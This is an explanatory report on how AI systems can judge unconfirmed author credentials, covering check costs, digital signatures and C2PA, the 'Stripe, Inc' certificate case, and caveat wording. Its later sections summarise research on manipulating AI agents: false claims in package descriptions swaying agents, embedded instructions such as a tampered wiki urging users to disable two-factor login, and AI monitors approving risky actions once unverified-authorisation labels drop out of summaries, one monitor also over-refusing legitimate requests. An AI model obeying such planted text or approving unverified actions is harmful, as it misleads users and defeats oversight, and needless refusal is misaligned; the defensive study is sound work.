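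An agent checking a credential can ask who could have written or changed each page that confirms it. The council's website, its press releases and the author's ORCID entries all come from the council or the author, so they are not independent confirmation. Almost anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, so the agent should follow its references, as fact-checkers do. The university's staff directory is outside the author's control if the agent reached it through ROR, and a valid digital signature from the university would be too. If every confirming page leads back to the author, the claim is still self-asserted, however many pages there are.

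### When a check is worth its cost

Checking an article costs much more than writing it. In *VEX-Bench*, generating a misleading article cost 1.45 cents on average and checking it cost 17.86 cents, about two thirds of which went to web searches. The gap was widest for articles from Grok 4.1 Fast, which cost 169 times as much to check as to write. Someone could therefore exhaust a fact-checking service cheaply.

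For a single question about medication, 18 cents is nothing. It becomes a real expense for a research agent that reads a hundred pages per report, or for a company that answers millions of questions a day. Checks also make users wait. A simple rule is to check a claim when

chance that the result changes the answer × harm avoided if it does > cost of the check

Checking an unsigned note that a museum closes on Mondays might have a 1% chance of changing the answer and saving the user a wasted trip worth $10. That check is worth 10 cents, so the agent should not spend 18 cents on it. If checking the glucose report has a 1% chance of stopping the agent from endorsing advice that would cause $2,000 of harm if followed, the check is worth $20. The agent should make that check even if the $20 estimate is 100 times too high, because it would still be worth more than 18 cents.

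The rule also helps an agent choose which checks to make. Looking up the council's company number in the register could hardly change the answer, so the agent can skip it and spend the money on checking the affiliation. If the agent would tell the patient to keep taking their tablets even if the university confirmed the author's post, checking the post cannot change that advice, though it could change how the agent describes the report.

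A check can also change a correct answer to a wrong one, for instance when a small but honest organisation is missing from a register. The agent should subtract the expected harm from such errors from the expected benefit of checking. This risk is another reason to prefer sources with good coverage.

The hardest input to estimate is the chance that a check's result will change the answer. A model that has already rated a document as credible will tend to estimate this chance as low, so it may skip a check it needs. Operators can require checks for certain subjects, such as changes to medication, so that those checks don't depend on the model's judgement, and leave the rule for everything else.

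AI systems can avoid repeat checks by saving the result for each publisher and using it for that publisher's later documents. A saved result needs an expiry date, because professors change jobs and regulators suspend licences.

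## What digital signatures and provenance metadata prove

A digital signature lets an institution confirm a document in advance, so an agent can check the confirmation from the file itself instead of searching for a supporting page. This check is very reliable for some questions and useless for others, and a single green tick may not show which questions it covers.

### From the hash to the issuer

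Suppose the PDF of the invented glucose report has a digital signature. Whoever signed it had a pair of keys, which are very large numbers: a private key that they kept secret and a public key that anyone can have. A tool that verifies the signature goes through five steps:

1. Hash the content. A hash is a short number that the tool calculates from the file's exact bytes. Changing one comma gives a different hash.
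2. Check the signature with the public key. The signer's software made the signature from the hash and the private key. If the signature matches the new hash, nobody has changed the content since someone with the private key signed it.
3. Follow the certificate to a trusted issuer. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person, organisation or product. The tool checks who signed the certificate, then who certified that issuer, until it reaches a name on a list it already trusts.
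4. Check expiry and revocation. Certificates run out, and an issuer can cancel one early, for instance because somebody has stolen the private key.
5. Read what the issuer vouches for. It may have checked a company's legal name, or only that someone controls an email address.

A toy version of RSA, a common signature method, shows how the second step works. In this example, the public key is the numbers 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the file's hash is 4. The signer raises 4 to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. Anyone can then raise 16 to the power 3, divide by 33 and get back 4 as the remainder. If someone edits the file so that its hash becomes 5, the signature still gives 4 and the check fails. Anyone could work out the private key from numbers this small, so real keys commonly use a number 617 digits long.

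A signature without a trusted time-stamp becomes invalid when its certificate expires, according to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA, 2025). A time-stamp from an independent authority shows that the file and signature already existed at a given moment, so a tool can still accept them years later.

Verification can produce four results, which a tool should distinguish. The table shows what each result would mean if the council had signed its own report.

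| Result | What establishes it | If the council signed the report |
|---|---|---|
| The file is unchanged | The hash matches the signature | It is the file the council signed |
| A key holder signed it | The signature matches the public key | Someone with the council's key signed it |
| The key belongs to a named body | The certificate leads to a trusted issuer | A body with the council's name exists |
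| That body vouches for this author | A signed statement about the author | The council vouches for the author, but the university does not |

The report could pass every check and still contain dangerous advice. If the university signed a statement that the professor wrote the report, that would be much better evidence of who wrote it, because the council could not produce that signature alone.

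A genuine signature may apply to an earlier version of the text. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim that one person approves and another then edits. The approval is authentic, but it refers to wording that readers no longer see. People can also add material to a PDF after somebody has signed it, so a tool should report whether the signature covers the whole current file.

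### Six kinds of signed evidence

Several systems use these steps, but their issuers vouch for different things. Reliable counts of how many documents use each system are hard to find, so the last column is a rough judgement.

| System | Who issues it | What it covers | Use for text and PDFs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA Content Credential | An approved issuer certifies a software or hardware product, which signs the file | The file and its recorded history | Possible but uncommon |
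| Identity assertion in a Content Credential | An organisation, or a service that checks people's identities | A named person's or body's part in the file | Rare |
| W3C Verifiable Credential | Anyone, including a university or licensing body | Statements about a person or thing | Rarely attached to a document |
| Electronic seal | A trust service that has checked the organisation | A file, usually a PDF | Established for official and business documents, rare for research reports |
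| Signed email | The sender's mail domain, or a certificate issuer | One message and usually its attachments | Domain signatures are routine, personal ones are not |
| Domain certificate | A certificate authority | The connection to a web address | Nearly universal for web pages, but it does not sign the files |

A Content Credential is a signed record of how someone made or changed a file. Since version 2.0 of the standard, in January 2024, the core signature has identified the product that made the record, not the author of the file. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* also separates "created" statements, which come from the signing product, from "gathered" ones, which the product's maker does not vouch for. If the glucose report's author typed a university affiliation into an editing program, the report could carry a valid signature from the program's maker even though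 the maker had never checked the affiliation.

Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) reported that product makers would at first declare for themselves that they met the requirements, because audits were complicated and the organisers wanted to start quickly. C2PA's *FAQs* now describe a conformance and security evaluation before a product can get a certificate.

To identify people and organisations, C2PA recommends an add-on from the Creator Assertions Working Group. An organisation can sign with its own certificate. An individual can use an intermediary that checks evidence such as social media accounts, professional accreditations and organisational affiliations, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative, which publishes software for Content Credentials. The working group's *Identity Assertion* treats the signature as a sign that the named person authorised the work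 or took part in it. The signature would therefore indicate whether the professor had anything to do with the glucose report, which a staff directory can't.

An intermediary that vouches for an author's identity must itself be trustworthy. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* warns that anyone can create one type of issuer identifier, and that a valid signature shows only who controls the identifier. The software therefore trusts an intermediary only after the operator lists it. But an identity from an unlisted intermediary does not invalidate the file, or lower its status if the product's own signature is trusted. A tool that reported only the overall status could therefore call a file "trusted" when nobody had validated its named author.

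IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, helps tools recognise publishers' signatures by keeping a list of their certificates, including those of Agence France-Presse and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. A similar list for universities would let a tool recognise a university's signature without judging each certificate itself.

Verifiable Credentials are a general format for signed statements, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) made version 2.0 a formal standard in May 2025. A university could use the format to issue a credential stating that someone is a professor of medicine, which the professor keeps and shows to anyone who needs to check. The credential confirms only the post, so the professor would also have to sign the report with a key that the credential identifies. The identity add-on for Content Credentials uses the same format for statements from intermediaries.

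Electronic seals are the most mature option for PDFs. A seal is an organisation's equivalent of a personal signature, and EU law presumes that a file with a "qualified" seal is intact and comes from the organisation it names. PDF software has supported certificates like these since 2000, according to C2PA, so any agent with the right library can check them. Contracts and official certificates often have a signature or a seal, but medical reports mostly don't.

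Signed email can help when an agent or its operator writes to a university to confirm that an author works there. Most large mail systems add a signature for the sender's domain, which shows that the reply passed through the university's system. The reply should still come from an office that keeps staff records. An attachment loses the signature once someone saves it and uploads it separately.

Control of a web domain is the evidence a search agent is most likely to have. When software opens a secure page, it checks that the certificate matches the address, as Stripe's *TLS Certificates* describes. An agent that fetches a staff page from the university's domain therefore has good evidence that the page came from the university's website. A valid certificate for the council's domain shows only that the agent reached the council's website, not that what the council wrote there is true.

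### The other Stripe, Inc

Basic web certificates required applicants only to show that they controlled a site's domain name. *Nope, this isn't the HTTPS-validated Stripe website you think it is* (l33tdawg, 2017) explains that "extended validation" certificates also required legal vetting. Browsers used to display the company's name from these certificates beside the web address, so the name looked like a check on who was behind the site.

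In 2017 the researcher Ian Carroll formed a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky. The payments company of the same name is from Delaware, as the Kentucky Secretary of State's *Annual Report* (2019) confirms. Carroll then obtained an extended-validation certificate for his company from the issuer Comodo. *Extended Validation Is Broken* (Bramus, 2018) quotes Carroll as saying that he paid $100 for the company and $77 for the certificate, and that the work took less than an hour. The certificate arrived about 48 hours after he formed the company.

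Willison (2017) noted in *12th December 2017* that Safari hid the web address and displayed "Stripe, Inc" in its place. This made the result especially convincing, and a criminal with such a certificate would not have needed an address that resembled the real one.

The certificate was accurate, so it was hard to tell what had gone wrong. Comodo CA (2018) revoked it in March 2018, then called the revocation an error and apologised, because Carroll had made no known attempt to deceive anyone. In April another issuer, GoDaddy, gave him a second certificate and apparently revoked it soon afterwards. In a mailing-list discussion that followed, Hardeman (2018), in *Sigh. stripe.ian.sh back with EV certificate for Stripe, Inc of Kentucky*, argued that the name would mislead ordinary users, who had only one Stripe in mind. Others replied that GoDaddy had followed the rules and that company names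 are not unique. Ryan Sleevi asked whether browsers were at fault for showing only part of what the certificate contained.

The certificate fully identified the Kentucky company, but browsers that displayed it showed at most the name and country, which were the same for both companies. An AI system would have the same problem if a verification tool gave it only "signed by Stripe, Inc". The tool should also provide the place of registration and the company number.

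Browsers gradually dropped the display. Safari stopped showing the company name in 2018. The Chrome team announced the same change on 8 August 2019 (O'Brien, 2019, *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators*), and Mozilla followed four days later. Computerworld's *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals* gave the planned release dates as 10 September for Chrome 77 and 22 October for Firefox 70. Both browsers moved the name to a panel that users had to click to open.

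Chromium, the project behind Chrome, based its decision only partly on Carroll's company. The main reason was research showing that people did not seem to behave more safely when the name was there. In *Intent to Ship*, Hofmann and Thayer (2019) cited certificates with colliding names and complained that nobody had fixed the problem in 18 months, but they also doubted whether users noticed when the name was missing.

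A valid signature cannot make up for what the issuer failed to check. Comodo established that a company called Stripe, Inc existed and that Carroll represented it. Its checks did not cover whether this was the Stripe that people would think of, and sound cryptography afterwards could not establish that. The glucose council could likewise register a real company, and every signature that followed would be valid.

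### Signatures that never reach the model

Many signatures disappear before an AI system sees the document. C2PA acknowledges that platforms routinely remove or corrupt Content Credentials, for example when a social network resizes an image. Its remedy is to store a copy of the credentials elsewhere and retrieve it using an invisible watermark or a fingerprint (a set of features calculated from the content). Fingerprints can match near-duplicates, so C2PA recommends that a person review the matches.

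Text is harder to protect than images. When a system extracts the words from a PDF, the result no longer has the bytes that the signer hashed, so the signature would not match even if it survived. A retrieval system that cuts the text into passages has the same problem. Operators can avoid it by keeping the original file and verifying its signature before extraction.

C2PA has methods for putting signed records into web pages, source code and plain text. The plain-text method encodes each byte of the record as one of 256 invisible characters, called variation selectors, which survive copying and pasting. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, object that this use breaks the rules of Unicode, the standard for representing text on computers. Software that removes invisible characters as a precaution against hidden instructions would also remove the record. According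 to Docs.rs' *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, the specification reserves the plain-text method for cases where no other is feasible.

Most genuine documents were never digitally signed, so a missing signature, like a missing ORCID validation, is almost no evidence against a document. It matters only when the supposed issuer signs every document of that kind, as with a bank that signs all its statements.

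### What a verification tool should report

A language model cannot verify a signature by reading it, because the check requires exact arithmetic on the original bytes, an up-to-date list of trusted issuers and often a query about whether the certificate has been revoked. The words "digitally signed by the University" and a picture of a seal in a PDF are both self-asserted claims. A model that can run code may be able to call a verification library, which does the check and returns a result for the model to read.

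Even a software check can be incomplete. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Beyond the Document*, tested packages that combine a finished report with its evidence and signatures. They recalculated the files' hashes, which matched those listed inside each package. They note that this did not validate the signers' certificates or the identity of whoever had approved the work. A package would also pass this test if someone had replaced both a file and its listed hash.

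The tool should therefore report each of the four results separately, with the issuer's name and what the issuer checked. It also needs a "could not check" value, since a revocation service may be offline.

An accurate report that a signature is valid can still mislead a model. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, asked AI agents to choose between two software packages (ready-made code that programmers add to their own). One publisher's description included a false claim about the rival package, such as that its developers had stopped working on it. Without any defence, an agent chose the dishonest publisher's package in all 72 cases. With a valid signature attached, it still did so in 69, and in 36 of the 72 replies it cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. The signature showed who had published the package but was not evidence about the rival package.

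### Who may make which claims

In October 2026, Louck and colleagues proposed that an agent should check whether a publisher is entitled to make a claim at all. They call this entitlement "standing". Let *s* be the speaker, *u* the subject of the claim and *p* the kind of claim. The claim is admissible if

*s* = *u*, or *s* is one of the bodies authorised to make claims of kind *p*

A publisher may describe its own package but may not declare a rival's obsolete, while the platform that lists the packages may declare any of them obsolete. To apply this rule, the agent must know who made each claim. It doesn't need to find out whether the rival's developers have really stopped work, which outsiders may be unable to do. Package platforms record who published each description, but that information tends to get lost when the description reaches the model as plain text.

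In one example, the publisher of a package called poolwarden presents it as the successor to connreef and falsely says that connreef's development is frozen. The platform's records showed that connreef had been updated 14 months more recently than poolwarden and had 69 times as many weekly downloads, but the agent installed poolwarden anyway. Under the rule, a language model would find the sentence about connreef, the platform's records would identify poolwarden's publisher as the speaker, and the software would delete the sentence before the agent decided.

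The researchers also tested whether it was enough to tell the agent who was speaking. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| What the researchers did | False claims that succeeded | Honest choices that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed each description to its publisher | 72 of 72 | 6.2% |
| Added a general warning as well | 51 of 72 | 9.3% |
| Marked the suspect sentence as unverified | 3 of 72 | 2.8% |
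| Deleted the suspect sentence | 0 of 72 | 2.6% |
| Deleted the whole description | 0 of 72 | 21.0% |

Attribution alone made no difference, because the agent repeated who had made the claim and then reasoned as if it were true. In the three cases where marking the sentence failed, the agent mistook the note for a warning from the platform about the honest package. Operators who add provenance labels to documents should test for this misreading, since a badly worded label can make a claim seem to have the operator's backing.

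Deleting sentences only where the standing check found a problem worked better still. Across two models, it stopped 130 of the 131 attacks that had succeeded without it, and it changed none of the 348 honest choices the researchers tested on one of them. The evidence has limits, though. The researchers wrote the false claims themselves. Two language models searched honest descriptions for suspect claims and flagged eight pairs of packages between them, but agreed on only two. On 13 further models, about a tenth of the successful attacks still worked after the sentence was deleted.

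The rule does little about self-asserted credentials, because it always lets publishers describe themselves. Both "We are an international council" and "I am a professor" would pass. An operator could write a stricter version in which only a university may confirm its own staff, but that amounts to requiring confirmation from the issuer. The rule would be more useful against the council's claims about other people's products, such as that patients no longer need a particular company's tablets.

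It would also be harder to apply outside a catalogue, because no platform records who wrote each page on the open web and an agent would have to rely on domains and signatures. A strict rule could also suppress criticism. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that it would block a true security warning about someone else's package unless the platform had authorised recognised security teams to issue one. In medicine, an operator could authorise drug regulators in the same way, but much useful criticism comes from people with no official role. Leigh Turner had no authority to speak for the stem-cell clinics whose listings he exposed, and a system that deleted claims like his would have protected the clinics.

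## What to do when a credential cannot be checked

Most documents an AI system reads have no signature from the institution they name, and registers leave out many honest authors. A chatbot without web access can't look anything up. The system still has to answer the user, so its operator needs a policy for credentials that nobody has confirmed.

### Three policies

Suppose the invented glucose report describes an eight-week study of twelve patients with no comparison group, and the system cannot confirm the author's university post. The operator could tell the system to do one of three things:

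- ignore the credential and judge only the content
- give the credential a small weight, based on how often such claims turn out to be true
- accept the credential provisionally unless the stakes are high

Judging only the content works well on this report. A model with ordinary medical knowledge can determine that such a small, short study cannot show that taking less medication is safe, whoever ran it. This approach gives the council no credit for its name and would not penalize an honest author for having no institution.

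The policy fails when the important facts lie outside the text. If the author had invented a two-year trial with 4,000 patients and a comparison group, the design would look sound and the model would have little reason to doubt the data. The model would also have to treat a drug regulator's warning about a contaminated batch of insulin like the same warning from a stranger. The policy is also hard to carry out. Khan and colleagues found that telling models not to favour any news source barely changed their preferences, so an operator would probably have to remove the names before the model read the text, which could also remove evidence against the publisher, such as a line showing that the council sells the supplement.

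Giving the credential a small weight leads to nearly the same answer on the glucose report, since a displayed registration added less than one percentage point in the earlier numerical example. Deciding what counts as a similar claim is difficult. Suppose that 95% of the university affiliations in medical documents are true, because most appear in journal articles, but only 40% are true in reports promoting a supplement. (Both figures are invented.) The affiliation on the glucose report belongs to both groups, so the system could treat it as almost certainly true or as probably false. The narrower group is usually the better guide, as long as authors can't easily leave it. A supplement seller can delete a "buy now" button in seconds but would find it harder to get the report into an established journal.

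The policy can also make its own rates less accurate. If AI systems start to reward university affiliations, people who promote supplements will print more of them.

Accepting a credential provisionally takes little effort and resembles how people treat a stranger's job title. A system could call the author a professor in a quick summary but require confirmation before advising anyone about medication. But the system often can't tell how high the stakes are. Someone who asks for a quick summary may be a patient deciding what to do about their medication, or may forward the summary to one.

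This policy also confuses belief with action. The stakes have no bearing on whether the author works at the university. They affect how sure a person should be before following the advice. If following correct advice brings a benefit *B*, and following wrong advice causes a harm *H*, a person should follow it only if the probability that it is correct is higher than

*H* / (*H* + *B*)

Suppose cutting the tablets would be worth $50 to the patient if the advice were right and would cause $2,000 of harm if it were wrong. The advice would then need to be about 98% likely to be right before the system should recommend following it. In the earlier example, even a confirmed affiliation raised the probability of the medical claim only to 78%, so the system should advise against cutting the tablets whether or not the author is a professor.

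The best approach seems to be for the system to judge as much of the content as it can and give an unconfirmed credential little or no weight for the rest. It should then use the stakes to decide how much independent evidence it needs before recommending anything. If the system can't judge the content, the stakes are high and no independent source exists, it should tell the user that it doesn't know.

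### What the developers' rules cover

Anthropic's and OpenAI's published guidelines for their models both treat instructions inside a document as information, whoever signed it, and are clearer about this than about credentials. In one example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a spam filter reads a comment advertising a cryptocurrency called PUGCOIN. The comment's author has added a note telling language models that it is "definitely not spam", and the correct response is to classify it as spam anyway.

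Users can choose to give a document authority. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki. Someone has tampered with the page, which now tells readers to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The assistant should point this out and ask the user before changing anything, because the user meant to rely on the IT department, which may not have written those lines. A credential can help show that a document is the one the user had in mind, but the authority still comes from the user. If a clinic told its chatbot to follow the national diabetes guideline, a professor's name on a separate report would not make that report part of the guideline.

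Both companies give more guidance about claims that users make about themselves. Askell and colleagues note that Claude usually cannot verify who it is talking to. They suggest imagining the range of people who might plausibly send a message and choosing the best response across all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are fine even if most senders mean harm. Claude should give operators less benefit of the doubt as their instructions become more dangerous, and should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. OpenAI asks its models to assume good intentions when a request from a user or developer is ambiguous.

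Document authors get much less attention than users. OpenAI tells its models to rely on evidence from reliable sources, and Anthropic advises its models to be sceptical of unreliable websites, but both leave the model to judge which sources are reliable. The difference is partly justified, because a user the model wrongly suspects loses help they asked for, while an author it wrongly doubts is usually not part of the conversation and may never find out.

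Anthropic's exercise could be extended to authors. A model reading the glucose report could imagine everyone who might publish a page that carries a professor's name and sells a supplement. The model would then be weighing the credential based on similar claims, so it would again have to decide which authors to imagine.

The gap may have narrowed. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 18 August 2026 to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The update could apply when a user repeats a credential from a document ("this Stanford professor has shown that…"). In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz includes claims of authority among the specific questions that Anthropic's constitution raises.

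OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution describe how the models are meant to behave, which may differ from how they do behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a target, usually up to three months ahead of current behaviour. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". Operators therefore still have to test the model they plan to use.

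### How to word an unchecked claim

A system that mentions an unconfirmed credential should state who asserted it and whether anyone checked it. The table gives possible wording for each verification status.

| Status | Wording |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | "The university's staff directory lists the author as a professor of medicine." |
| Contradicted | "The author lists a post at the university, but the university told us that they have never worked there." |
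| Not found | "The author lists a post at the university. I couldn't find them in its staff directory, which may be incomplete." |
| Never checked | "The author lists a post at the university. I haven't checked this." |

Systems can easily attribute the wrong thing. The sentence "According to a professor at the university, patients can cut their medication" attributes the medical advice to the author, but it states as fact that the author is a professor, which the system has not confirmed.

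The choice of verb also matters, because "claims" can sound like an accusation, while "lists" is neutral. If a system checked no affiliations but wrote "claims to work at" for unfamiliar universities and "works at" for famous ones, it would be passing its own assumptions to the reader.

An OpenAI example about a company takeover is a useful model for handling a credential that cannot be checked. The user asks why one company wants to buy another. A good answer gives the reasons suggested in reports and says that neither company has confirmed them. One bad answer states the reasons as facts, and another dismisses the question as speculation.

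The system should also tell the user what evidence would settle their question. An email from the university's staff office could confirm the author's position. But a patient deciding about medication needs different evidence, such as a large controlled trial or a statement from a recognised diabetes organisation. Sending the patient to check the author's employment would waste their time and might suggest that confirming it would make the advice safe.

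It is often best to leave the credential out. OpenAI advises models to omit a detail they are unsure of if the response doesn't need it. A system can write "a small study of a supplement" instead of "a professor's study of a supplement", so that it doesn't have to qualify the affiliation. But it should not omit anything that would change how the user sees the report, such as that the publisher sells the supplement. OpenAI treats deliberately withholding such information as a form of lying.

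The possible harm should determine how prominently the system states its uncertainty. OpenAI asks for more explicit warnings when a wrong answer could cause serious harm, but it also ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right one. The system should therefore be tentative about who wrote the glucose report and firm that the user should not cut tablets because of it.

### Three answers to the glucose report

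A casual reader asks a chatbot without web access what the report is about. The chatbot might answer:

> It's about a supplement for people with type 2 diabetes. The author followed twelve people for eight weeks and concludes that people who take it can cut their medication. The study had no comparison group and was far too short to show that this is safe, so it isn't a good reason to change any tablets. The publisher is called the International Council for Glucose Safety, and I haven't checked who they are.

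The chatbot doesn't mention the author's university because the summary doesn't need it. The user didn't ask for advice, but the chatbot includes the warning about tablets because it can't tell whether the user has diabetes.

A researcher asks an agent to include the report in a literature review. This agent has looked up the credentials, with the results described earlier. It might write:

The International Council for Glucose Safety published an eight-week study of a supplement in twelve patients and concluded that it lets people reduce their medication. The study's trial registry entry contains no results, and the repository that hosts the report does not review uploads. The author lists a university post that we could not confirm in the staff directory on 5 December 2026. We gave the study no weight because it had no comparison group and was too short to assess the safety of reducing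 medication.

A researcher can use this extra detail to repeat the checks. The last sentence is also fair, because the agent discounts the study for its design, not its unfamiliar publisher. The agent would have to treat a study with the same design from a famous university the same way.

A patient asks whether they can take fewer tablets:

> No, please don't cut your tablets because of this report. It covers only twelve people over eight weeks, with no comparison group, so it can't show that taking less medication is safe. I couldn't confirm who wrote it, but my answer would be the same if the author were a professor. Your doctor or pharmacist can tell you whether any change would be safe for you. If you have already cut down, contact them today. Get urgent help if you become very thirsty, keep vomiting or feel confused.

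The chatbot should give the patient the decision first. It should then say, in one sentence, that it couldn't check the credential and that confirming it wouldn't change the advice. Without that second point, a patient who later found the professor on the university's website might conclude that the chatbot had been wrong.

### How "unverified" disappears

A system can word a claim carefully when it first reads a document and still lose the caveat before the user sees an answer. A research agent's notes on the glucose report might change like this:

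1. "The author lists a post at the university (not confirmed) and reports that twelve patients were able to cut their medication."
2. "University professor reports that patients cut their medication."
3. "University research shows that patients can cut their medication."

Each note is a plausible shortening of the one before. But the third presents the claim as an institution's research finding, even though the author's position there was never confirmed, and an agent that sees only this note cannot tell that anything is missing.

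Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, studied a similar loss in systems where one AI component proposes an action and a monitor, also an AI component, approves or refuses it. Hu kept the action and the statement that someone had authorised it the same, but varied whether the monitor saw a label marking the authorisation as unverified. Monitors that had heeded the label approved risky actions far more often once it was removed. The experiments involved permission to act, not authors' credentials, so the size of the effect may differ for affiliations.

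Ordinary summaries sometimes weakened or dropped the label without anyone tampering with the messages, and compressing notes for an agent's memory did so much more often. A better summariser kept the wording nearly every time, but the monitors still approved many risky actions. Some of its summaries stated the authorisation as the main point and put the caveat at the end, where it was no longer clearly connected to the claim.

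Hu also found that monitors were less cautious when the note described the authorisation as reported by the requester than when it described it as unverified. For the glucose report, "according to the council" would therefore be a poor substitute for "not confirmed", at least in notes that another model will read.

Prompts did not reliably fix the problem. When Hu told monitors to accept only verified authorisation, some followed the instruction, some remained vulnerable and one began to refuse many legitimate requests. Monitors that saw the label also refused more safe requests. An agent that reads "unverified" beside an affiliation might likewise become suspicious of everything in the document, including a sound description of how a drug works.

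Hu recommends storing the verification status as structured data attached to the claim, so that it doesn't depend on how a model rewrites a sentence. The paper does not build or test a complete system of this kind. A record for the glucose report might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The author is a professor at the university |
| Who made it | The council, in its own report |
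| Status | Not found |
| Where the system looked | The university's staff directory |
| Date | 5 December 2026 |

Ordinary software should copy the record from one step to the next, rather than a model, which might shorten it. The system also needs a rule for notes that are too short to include the status. The simplest rule is to drop the affiliation too, so that the second note above would become "Small study reports that patients cut their medication". Before the answer reaches the user, a final check can find every named person and institution and compare the wording with the stored records. A model would probably have to do the matching, since the answer may describe the same person differently, and the model will sometimes make mistakes.

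Operators also need to ask explicitly whether a credential was verified. When other software will use a model's output, OpenAI wants the model to make only the changes requested. An operator who asks for "just a one-sentence summary" in a pipeline may therefore get no warning that the credential is unverified.

### The cost of distrusting everyone

An operator might prefer the simpler rule of disregarding any document whose author the system can't confirm. This would stop the glucose report, but it would also exclude many honest authors, and some groups far more than others.

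Suppose, for illustration, that a system can confirm the affiliations of 70% of honest researchers at well-known universities and 20% of those at small ones. A rule that excludes anyone whose affiliation can't be confirmed would exclude 30% of the first group and 80% of the second. The real gap could be wide, judging by how few ORCID affiliations lower-ranked institutions have validated. Independent authors would do worst, since they have no institution to vouch for them.

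Some authors whose credentials cannot be checked know things that institutions have missed or would rather not publish. Linda Smith, the retired hospital administrator, did not need a credential in stem-cell research to report that StemGenex's trial listing omitted the fee, and a journalist could check her report with a phone call. A system that required a confirmed affiliation would have discarded her account and accepted the clinic's page on a government website.

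Distrust can also lead a system to reject real products, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in the small test involving OpenClaw.

Language models show a related bias when they review papers. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) had a model evaluate economics papers while they varied the authors' affiliations, reputations and genders. Across 27,090 evaluations, the model was good at telling stronger papers from weaker ones, but it also favoured authors from prominent institutions, well-known economists and men.

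Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) ran similar controlled experiments in *Justice in Judgment* and consistently found a bias towards highly ranked institutions. Some biases were easier to see in the probabilities a model assigned to each possible rating than in the rating it chose, so a journal that audited only the final ratings could miss them. The 2026 experiments by Khan and colleagues had similar results, though they varied the venue rather than the authors' university.

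Affiliation may be weak but real evidence of a paper's reliability, since reviewers rarely see the raw data and a university with a research integrity office may catch some misconduct before publication. But an editor who asks for a review wants an opinion on the paper, and if the review and the editor both take the university's reputation into account, it counts twice. Favourable reviews also help an institution's researchers publish, which raises its ranking and may earn the next paper a better review.

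OpenAI has a rule for a simpler case, which is that a model that grades a proof of Pythagoras's theorem five out of five when the student is called Mike should give the same proof five when the student is called Maria. Everything needed to grade a proof is on the page, so the name adds nothing. Most of what a reviewer needs is also in the paper, and journals can easily remove names before a model sees it. Judging content alone is therefore a good policy for model-written reviews, provided that someone else checks for invented authors and data.

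For other documents, a fairer rule is to treat an unconfirmed affiliation as if the author had listed none. The author then gets no credit for the affiliation but keeps whatever credit the content deserves. But a contradicted claim should count against the author, as should a failed search in a register that would normally list them.

### When caveats stop working

If an AI system labels every unconfirmed credential, users who see "I haven't checked this" in every answer may stop noticing it, even when it matters. OpenAI makes a similar point about agents that ask permission for trivial actions, which could get users into the habit of approving everything. In March 2026, OpenAI responded to user complaints by changing its GPT-5.3 Instant model to reduce unnecessary caveats and other interruptions to conversations. This shows that people find caveats annoying, but not that they stop reading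 them.

The objection is a good argument against routine caveats. OpenAI's rule of thumb is to express uncertainty when it would, or should, influence what the user does. Whether a web page really comes from a museum might matter to someone planning a long trip there but not to someone who lives next door. A caveat should also give the user a specific fact to act on, such as "I couldn't find the author in the university's staff directory", rather than a warning that could appear under any answer, such as "AI can make mistakes, so verify important information".

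Using fewer caveats can also mislead users. If an agent qualifies three affiliations in a report and states 20 others plainly, a reader could reasonably think that it has confirmed the 20. The agent can avoid this by leaving out credentials it hasn't checked. A review that cites 60 studies for their findings and methods doesn't need to say where the authors work. If four of those studies support the main conclusion and their authors' expertise matters, the agent should check those authors' credentials and put the result beside each study.

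In a long report, a small mark beside a name could open the stored record, so that researchers can see what the system checked and casual readers aren't interrupted. A warning about medication should appear in the text itself, because a patient may never click on a mark.
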